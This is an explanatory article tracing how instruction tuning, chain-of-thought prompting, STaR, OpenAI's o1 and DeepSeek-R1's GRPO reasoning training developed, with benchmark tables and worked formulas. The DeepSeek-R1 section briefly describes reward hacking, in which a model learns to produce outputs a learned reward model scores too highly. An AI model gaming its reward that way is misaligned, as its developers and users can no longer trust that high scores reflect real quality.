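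Preference is also an imperfect measure of quality. Labelers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and most comparisons got only one labeler's judgment. Random disagreement averages out over many comparisons, so it can't explain a preference of 85%, but any tastes the labelers shared would still affect the result. OpenAI could have shaped those tastes by writing the labelers' instructions and answering their questions about difficult cases. The labelers also had to guess from the prompt alone what customers wanted.

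One of the paper's examples shows how such a preference can get into a model. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several possibilities, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges partly because they told labelers to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of the model's knowledge.

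### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. The researchers call this loss of capability from making a model behave as people want an "alignment tax", and they worried that a large loss would lead developers to skip such training. The table compares three 175-billion-parameter models: GPT-3 with no fine-tuning, a version whose reinforcement learning used only the reward and the drift penalty, and InstructGPT, whose training included the pretraining term. SQuADv2 and DROP both consist of questions about passages, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic.

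| Test | GPT-3 | Without pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
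| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without the pretraining term, the model lost about a third of its translation score. Customers rarely asked for tasks like these, and the reward did not penalize the loss of skills that their prompts didn't use. Reinforcement learning wasn't the only cause, since the supervised model's score on DROP with no examples had already fallen to 15.8.

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. Its translation scores stayed below GPT-3's. On DROP, InstructGPT scored little more than half of GPT-3's result when the prompt contained no examples, but came within two points of it when the prompt contained some. The model had evidently kept most of the skill but no longer showed it without examples. Style may be part of the reason, because these tests compare the output with a short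 reference answer, and a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points for the extra words even when it is right.

A stronger drift penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measured drift from GPT-3 itself. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover fully, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve how the model handles other kinds of text.

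Most of the compute in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage probably went on preserving abilities GPT-3 already had. To do this, the team mixed in eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, or about two million in all. If each example filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, they came to 4.2 billion tokens and used about 51 of the stage's 60 petaflop/s-days, leaving about 9 for learning from the reward.

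### ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, made InstructGPT models the default on its API on January 27, 2022, and launched ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. OpenAI (2022) calls ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and describes nearly the same three training steps. The main change was in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. It also took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had the trainers rank them.

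The ChatGPT launch post compares its response with InstructGPT's when asked to describe Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. But ChatGPT still had some of InstructGPT's faults, including wordiness, which OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive.

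AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported more than a million users in less than a week. The Swiss bank UBS estimated about 100 million monthly users in January 2023. OpenAI later began to publish weekly figures, which a Chinese technology site collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026):

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
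| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion |

The July 2025 figure of about 700 million was already close to 10% of the world's adults, according to Quartz. Growth then slowed for a time, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) cites a report that the first billion came seven months later than OpenAI had projected. OpenAI said at a briefing on December 2, 2026 that it had more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

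These numbers don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because too much else changed at the same time. ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 and was newer than InstructGPT's base model. It was free and ran on a web page where anyone could type a question and then a follow-up, while API users worked through a developer's test page or wrote a program. The later figures also reflect several generations of newer models, including reasoning models.

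The timing suggests that access mattered a great deal. Instruction-following models had been the default on OpenAI's API for ten months without drawing anything like the public attention ChatGPT did. OpenAI had trained them on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method. A closer comparison to ChatGPT is text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF. VentureBeat (2022) reports that OpenAI announced it on the Monday of ChatGPT's launch week. Developers could use it before ChatGPT was out, but the surge of public interest came two days later, when OpenAI released the free chat page.

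The training also helped ChatGPT in a way that a free web page alone could not. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to prompted GPT-3 in 71% of comparisons. Some API customers had already turned GPT-3 into a chatbot by starting the prompt with a description of a helpful assistant and a few lines of sample dialogue. OpenAI could have put a similar prompt behind a web page in 2020, but a base model that sometimes answers a question with more questions would have frustrated people who had never heard of prompting. Separating the effect of the training from that of the page would have required offering the public the same free page with an untuned GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to run that experiment.

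## From chain-of-thought prompting to OpenAI's o1

Instruction tuning taught models to answer requests, but in 2022 even the largest ones still got most grade-school word problems wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google found a way to triple these models' scores without further training. They wrote eight example problems for the prompt and put a step-by-step solution before each answer. The baseline was an ordinary few-shot prompt, whose examples gave only the answers.

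The gains were largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

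The best earlier result was 55%, from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on these problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. Small models mostly got worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps. Easy problems left little room for improvement. On problems that need only one operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt.

Measuring GPT-3 with the ordinary few-shot prompt underestimated its capability by a factor of three on this test. A good prompt could also be hard to find. Two of the researchers failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, and then a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

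In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) showed that chain-of-thought prompting could work without worked examples. The researchers added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model its own response and asked for the final answer. This raised an instruction-tuned GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight examples that gave answers but no working, the same model reached only 15.6%. PaLM, which had no instruction tuning, rose from 12.5% to 43.0%, so the effect doesn't depend on that training.

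The added sentence didn't help with commonsense questions, where GPT-3's score on one dataset fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. A weak baseline also inflated one of the most striking gains. When GPT-3 had to track a coin through four possible flips, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. But rewording the request for an answer, without prompting any reasoning, raised the baseline to 53.8%, about the same as guessing.

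### Why written steps help

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the question is. This limit matters for problems like one in Wei and colleagues' tests, which asks how long a ship's return trip takes if it sails out at 10 miles an hour from 1 to 4 p.m. and returns at 6 miles an hour.

To answer "5" immediately, the model has to compute the sailing time, the distance and the return time in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that the ship sails for 3 hours, that number becomes part of the text it uses to compute later tokens. It then needs one multiplication to get 30 miles and one division to get 5 hours. A 40-token solution also gets about 40 times as much computation as a one-token answer.

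The largest PaLM solved the problem this way. The 62-billion-parameter version also found the 3 hours, but then multiplied them by the return speed and answered 18.

Wei and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the extra computation from that of the steps' content. They had the largest LaMDA model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. LaMDA solved 6.4% of GSM8K this way, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary prompt and 14.3% for a chain of thought. When it wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The content of the steps evidently matters, and so does writing them before the answer. But a row of dots is usually shorter than a full solution, so the experiment doesn't rule out some benefit from the extra computation.

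### Voting over many chains

In these experiments the model always chose the most likely next token, which gave one chain of thought per question. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues added some randomness, sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer. This method, called self-consistency or majority voting, raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 56.5% to 74.4%, and Google later used it with Flan-PaLM. Kojima and colleagues reached 70.1% with PaLM by combining majority voting with their one added sentence.

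Voting works when the right answer appears in more chains than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its chains and no single wrong answer in more than 15%. Out of 40 chains, about 16 will give the right answer and about 6 at most will give any other, so the vote nearly always succeeds. If the right answer appears in only 20% of chains and one wrong answer appears in 30%, the vote usually fails. Even then, the chance that at least one of the 40 chains is right, known as pass@40, is over 99.9%.

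The probabilities PaLM assigned to its chains were a poor guide to which ones were good. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the chain's probability, adjusted for length, the score was 74.1%, about the same as with a plain count. Voting also takes 40 times as much computation to generate the answers, and it works only when a program can compare the final answers.

### Training on chains that reached the right answer

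During training, developers can use known answers to pick out the successful chains. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a paper from Stanford and Google that appeared in March 2022, used this to turn chain-of-thought prompting into a training method:

1. Give the model a few worked examples and have it write a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the chains that end in the right answer.
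3. For the questions it got wrong, show the model the right answer as a hint and ask for a new chain. Keep this chain if it reaches the answer, but remove the hint from the training example.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then use the new model to repeat the process.

The third step is there because the model otherwise learns nothing from questions it can't yet solve. Without the hints, the method closely resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To increase the expected reward J, training would follow the gradient

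$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where x_i is a question, y_i its correct answer, and r̂_i and ŷ_i are the chain and answer the model produced. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so wrong attempts drop out and right ones become more likely. Fine-tuning on the filtered chains does approximately the same thing.

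The STaR experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% with a chain-of-thought prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 72.5% after STaR. A fine-tuned GPT-3, 30 times as large, scored 73.0%. When prompted to add two-digit numbers, GPT-J got less than 1% of the sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy on adding numbers of up to five digits was 89.5%. The gain on GSM8K was much smaller, from 3.1% to 10.7%.

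STaR trains the model on any chain of thought that ends in the correct answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. On five-way multiple-choice questions, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Making the sampling more random worsened the problem, because the model more often reached the right answer through bad reasoning and was then trained on that reasoning.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes two extensions of this idea. V-STaR used wrong solutions as well as correct ones to train a model that judges solutions, and improved test accuracy by 4% to 17% on mathematics and code. Quiet-STaR trains a model to generate short internal thoughts alongside each token it predicts.

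### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. According to the post, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working.

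OpenAI's post about o1 omits the base model and its size, the training problems, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward and the amount of compute. o1 improved most in mathematics and programming, so it was likely trained on automatically checkable answers, but this is an inference. DeepSeek published a detailed method for this kind of training in January 2025.

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's unaltered reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep others from training models on o1's reasoning.

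The table compares o1 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, and with o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day. AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematics students in the United States. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Codeforces is a programming competition site that rates its contestants on the Elo scale used in chess.

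| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

On AIME, o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer. Voting among 64 answers raised the older GPT-4o's score by only four points, leaving it far below o1's. OpenAI published no token counts, so outsiders can't compare the models at equal test-time compute.

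The o1 column also shows the model at its highest test-time compute setting. At launch, the public got o1-preview instead, whose lead over GPT-4o on AIME was 35 points with one answer per problem. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a later review of the year in reasoning models, gives that lead as 43 points, which matches the scores with voting.

More attempts per problem raised scores further. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per AIME question and picked among them with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93%. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students, OpenAI gave a version of o1 more training in programming. It scored 213 points when OpenAI's selection method chose the 50 submissions allowed per problem, and would have averaged 156 with random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, enough for a gold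 medal, so the model could write much better programs than the selection method could identify within the limit of 50.

### Reading the two curves

The launch post has two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME with one answer per question. One shows accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications. A straight line on such a chart has the form

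$$A = a + b \log_{10} C$$

where A is accuracy, C is compute, and b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Suppose b is 20 and a model scores 40% when it thinks for 1,000 tokens. It would need 10,000 tokens to score 60% and 100,000 to score 80%. The first 20 points cost 9,000 extra tokens per question and the next 20 cost 90,000. The line must also flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

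A long chain may be worth that much compute for a difficult proof, but not for a question the model can already answer directly. Voting took even more compute for each point o1 gained. Sampling 64 answers instead of one added nine points on AIME, or about five points for each tenfold increase in compute.

### Where o1 did not help

OpenAI had people compare anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult, open-ended prompts. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview wasn't suited to every use. Sequoia Capital's page for an interview with three of the researchers, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, likewise describes o1 as better at mathematics than at essay writing.

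o1's gains over GPT-4o were uneven even on exams. With one answer per question, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics on GPQA, but only 8 points higher in biology. On MMLU it scored 90.8%, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4o and 92.3% for o1-preview. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on abstract puzzles, found that o1 performed only modestly on them despite its exam results.

Extended reasoning can also make performance worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which o1-preview's accuracy on tasks from cognitive psychology was up to 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o answering directly.

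### Why it took more than two years

OpenAI released o1 thirty-two months after Wei and colleagues' paper and thirty months after STaR. Documented technical limits explain part of the delay. STaR needs a model that can already solve some of its training problems. GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, was too weak to get started even on arithmetic, and GPT-J reached only 10.7% on GSM8K after dozens of rounds. The training was also slow, because the model had to write out its attempts before it could learn from them, so Zelikman and colleagues had to cap the number of training steps on GSM8K.

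PaLM already solved more than half of GSM8K in 2022, so weak models can't be the whole explanation. Researchers had also already thought of training on reasoning. Google put chains of thought into Flan-PaLM's training data that same year, and Sequoia Capital calls combining language models with deep reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading labs.

Anything beyond this is conjecture. Training a model to reason at length may only work once it can sometimes solve problems that need long reasoning, and GPT-4o's 9.3% on AIME suggests that models were only beginning to solve such problems in competition mathematics in 2024. OpenAI may have needed time to make reinforcement learning stable over long chains, or it may have put more effort into ChatGPT after its launch. It may also have had strong results well before it released o1 in September 2024, in which case the discovery came sooner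 than the release date suggests.

### Step-by-step prompts and thinking effort now

By the time o1 came out, asking a model to reason step by step had become much less useful. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) repeated the chain-of-thought experiments on newer chat models. Across all models combined, the largest improvement on any test was 2.78 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

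According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's documentation advised o1 users to avoid step-by-step prompts because the model already reasons internally, and warned that some familiar prompting techniques could hurt performance. An independent test later supported this advice. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step prompts gave reasoning models only marginal gains while increasing response time by 20% to 80%. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the gains as 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, two small OpenAI reasoning models.

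Step-by-step prompting still had large effects in both directions in tests from 2026. *Omanic* (2026) tests models on questions that require several facts in sequence. On the multiple-choice version, the prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 67.2% to 75.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 62.8% to 54.6%. It improved both models' scores when they had to supply the answer themselves. It also made Gemini 3 Flash's output about 175 times as long. If that model's built-in thinking was off, its gain is the effect that Wei and colleagues found in 2022. The prompt added something to reasoning training only if the thinking was on.

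*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) found a similar split on spatial problems. At one level of difficulty, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 10.2% to 42.7%, while a small Qwen model lost 15.6 points. Some of the losses at the hardest level occurred because many models, after writing out their reasoning, failed to return their answers in the strict machine-readable format required. Mistral-7B's share of valid outputs fell from 70.4% to 7.3%.

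Developers now mostly control reasoning through settings. OpenAI sold o3 and o4-mini alongside a separate family of GPT models, and its *Reasoning best practices* advised users on which to choose for a task. Later models let users adjust reasoning effort within a single model. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, then used a step-by-step prompt to make it deliberate.

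Other systems let the user set a budget for thinking tokens, and some automatically adjust how long they think. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as models that adjust automatically, but reports that telling a model to "think hard" gives more consistent results than relying on this adjustment.

The reasoning setting can greatly change how many tokens a model uses. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on one collection of benchmarks with reasoning on and 55 with it off, but used 160 million tokens instead of 7.4 million, about 22 times as many. Models also differ in how efficiently they reason. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 earned the same score on that collection, but Claude used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million.

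## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning training described in public

OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model with exam results similar to o1's, and let anyone download its parameters. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of two models. R1-Zero had reasoning training and no other post-training, so it better isolates the effect of reasoning training. R1, the version DeepSeek offered to users, combined reasoning training with instruction tuning.

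Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 37 billion of those parameters.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

A base model continues text, so DeepSeek used a prompt to get it to answer questions. The prompt describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a problem and then answers it, and it asks for the reasoning and the answer between separate markers. The team deliberately didn't tell the model to check its work or try several approaches, to see which habits the training would produce without such advice.

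The first version of the paper said little about the training questions, and an outside analysis, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), called their sources unknown. A later version lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is correct.

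Each training step had four parts:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all.
2. A program scored them. A mathematics answer earned 1 if its final result matched the reference and 0 if it didn't, and code had to pass a set of tests. A separate reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right markers.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question.
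4. It adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on about 5.3 million of the model's own answers. Nobody wrote worked solutions for it or ranked its outputs. DeepSeek also avoided a learned reward model like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In a long training run, a model tends to start producing outputs that such a reward model scores too highly, a problem called reward hacking.

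### Comparing answers to the same question

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and DeepSeek had published it in early 2024. It gives each answer a number, the advantage, which says how strongly to encourage or discourage that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers to the question (16 for R1-Zero), and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The same calculation for other groups gives:

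| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer and strongly discourages a rare wrong one. If all the answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

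The advantages then enter the quantity that training tries to maximize:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For a right answer, raising ρ_i increases J, but only up to 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, making that answer more than 1.2 times as likely before the model wrote new ones would not increase J any further. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, as in InstructGPT. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but let the model move far from the base model over the whole run.

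PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This is hard for long reasoning because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead and needs no second network. In DeepSeek's own test on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it takes less computation and is easier to run.

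### Why the base model must sometimes succeed

A base model that never solves a problem can't learn from it this way. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 16 answers will include at least one success about 15% of the time. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%. STaR got around this by showing the model the right answer as a hint, but R1-Zero's training had no such step.

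DeepSeek ran into this limit, or a similar one, in its early experiments. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method needs a large base model.

Besides a model's size, what it learned in pretraining evidently affects how much it can gain from this kind of reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, used similar training on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first gave the same model more pretraining on mathematical text, reinforcement learning raised its average from 6.0% to 14.8%.

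### The gain on AIME and the choice of baseline

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, with one answer per question, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end (71.0% in the first version of the paper). Majority voting raised the score to 86.7%. o1 scored 74.4% with one answer per question and 83.3% with majority voting.

The improvement was mostly gradual, but accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. An answer cut off before it reaches a result gets no reward, so part of the jump probably came from letting the model finish more of its answers.

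The 62-point gain is R1-Zero's improvement over a base model that had no post-training and scored 15.6%. DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-tuned model built on the same base, already scored 39.2%, more than a third of the way from the base model's score to the final R1's 79.8%. Reasoning training roughly doubled the score of the model that people could use before, which is still a very large improvement.

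AIME 2025 is a better test because DeepSeek had finished training before the exam took place. V3 solved an average of 3.3 of the 15 problems (22%), and R1 solved 11.3 (75%). Compared with the previous year's exam, V3's score fell much more than R1's. The gap between the two models therefore doesn't depend on R1 having seen the problems.

R1 also uses far more test-time compute. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, it solved 61.8%, using an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Guo and colleagues then sampled 16 answers from GPT-4o for each problem and took a majority vote. This used more tokens in total than R1 but barely improved the score. Extra tokens evidently helped R1 more in one long chain than they helped GPT-4o in many short ones. However, GPT-4o had different pretraining, so V3 would have been a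 better baseline for this test too.

Even the wording of the prompt can change the baseline. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on their five tests. It averaged 0.0% with R1-Zero's prompt, 26.5% with the prompt Qwen's developers use and 38.2% with the question alone. After reinforcement learning it averaged 51.4%. The measured gain from the same training is therefore 51, 25 or 13 points, depending on the baseline prompt.

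### The "aha moment" and longer answers

During training, one version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then restarted the derivation. Guo and colleagues present this as an example of reinforcement learning producing a strategy that nobody had taught the model. They also found that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

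To check whether the behavior was new, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions with R1-Zero's prompt. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and similar remarks, and sometimes went back over its work, but R1-Zero did so more often. Reinforcement learning seems to have made an existing behavior more common. Whether the same is true of the model's problem-solving in general is a larger question.

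Longer answers may also explain the rise in word counts. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek's figures are counts per answer, these words may not have become more common relative to the rest of the text.

It is also unclear how much this reconsidering helps. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, since the model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly. It may also help during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

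The growth in answer length is the other disputed point. DeepSeek treats it as the model learning to spend more time on hard problems. Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO itself encourages long wrong answers, because in its usual form it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 10,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. For right answers, the same division favors short ones.

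Dr. GRPO, a proposed correction to GRPO, removes the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers grew longer under both versions while the reward was rising. Once progress slowed, answers kept growing longer under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

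How much of this applies to R1-Zero is uncertain. The formula in DeepSeek's paper has no division by length, but the code may still include it. Liu and colleagues found the division in the code of five open-source PPO projects, even though PPO's formula doesn't have it. Their measurements of R1-Zero suggest that the bias isn't the main explanation. Right answers grew from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206, about eightfold in both cases. A bias toward short right answers and long wrong ones should have made the wrong answers grow faster. The comparison is only suggestive, because R1-Zero also solved harder problems than the base model did, and these need longer solutions.

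### Combining reasoning training with instruction tuning

R1-Zero was a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, and it was bad at following instructions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages, the first three of which produced the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. **Dev1.** DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
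2. **Dev2.** Reinforcement learning followed on reasoning questions, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. **Dev3.** DeepSeek used the model from the second stage to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. **R1.** A last round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning questions with general requests, which learned reward models scored for helpfulness and harmlessness.

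The table shows the scores at each of these stages. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use another language model to judge open-ended answers. CNMO is a Chinese high school mathematics olympiad.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
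| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

Reasoning training alone made the model worse at following instructions than V3-Base, which had scored 58.6 on IF-Eval. The first round of fine-tuning recovered that loss but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and the next round of reinforcement learning regained most of those points. The final model, R1, followed instructions almost as well as V3 and scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME. The two kinds of post-training mostly improved different things, and a developer could combine them in one model.

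The combination lowered some benchmark scores, a loss similar to InstructGPT's alignment tax. R1 scored nine points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and four points lower on GPQA. The reward for staying in one language also slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model.

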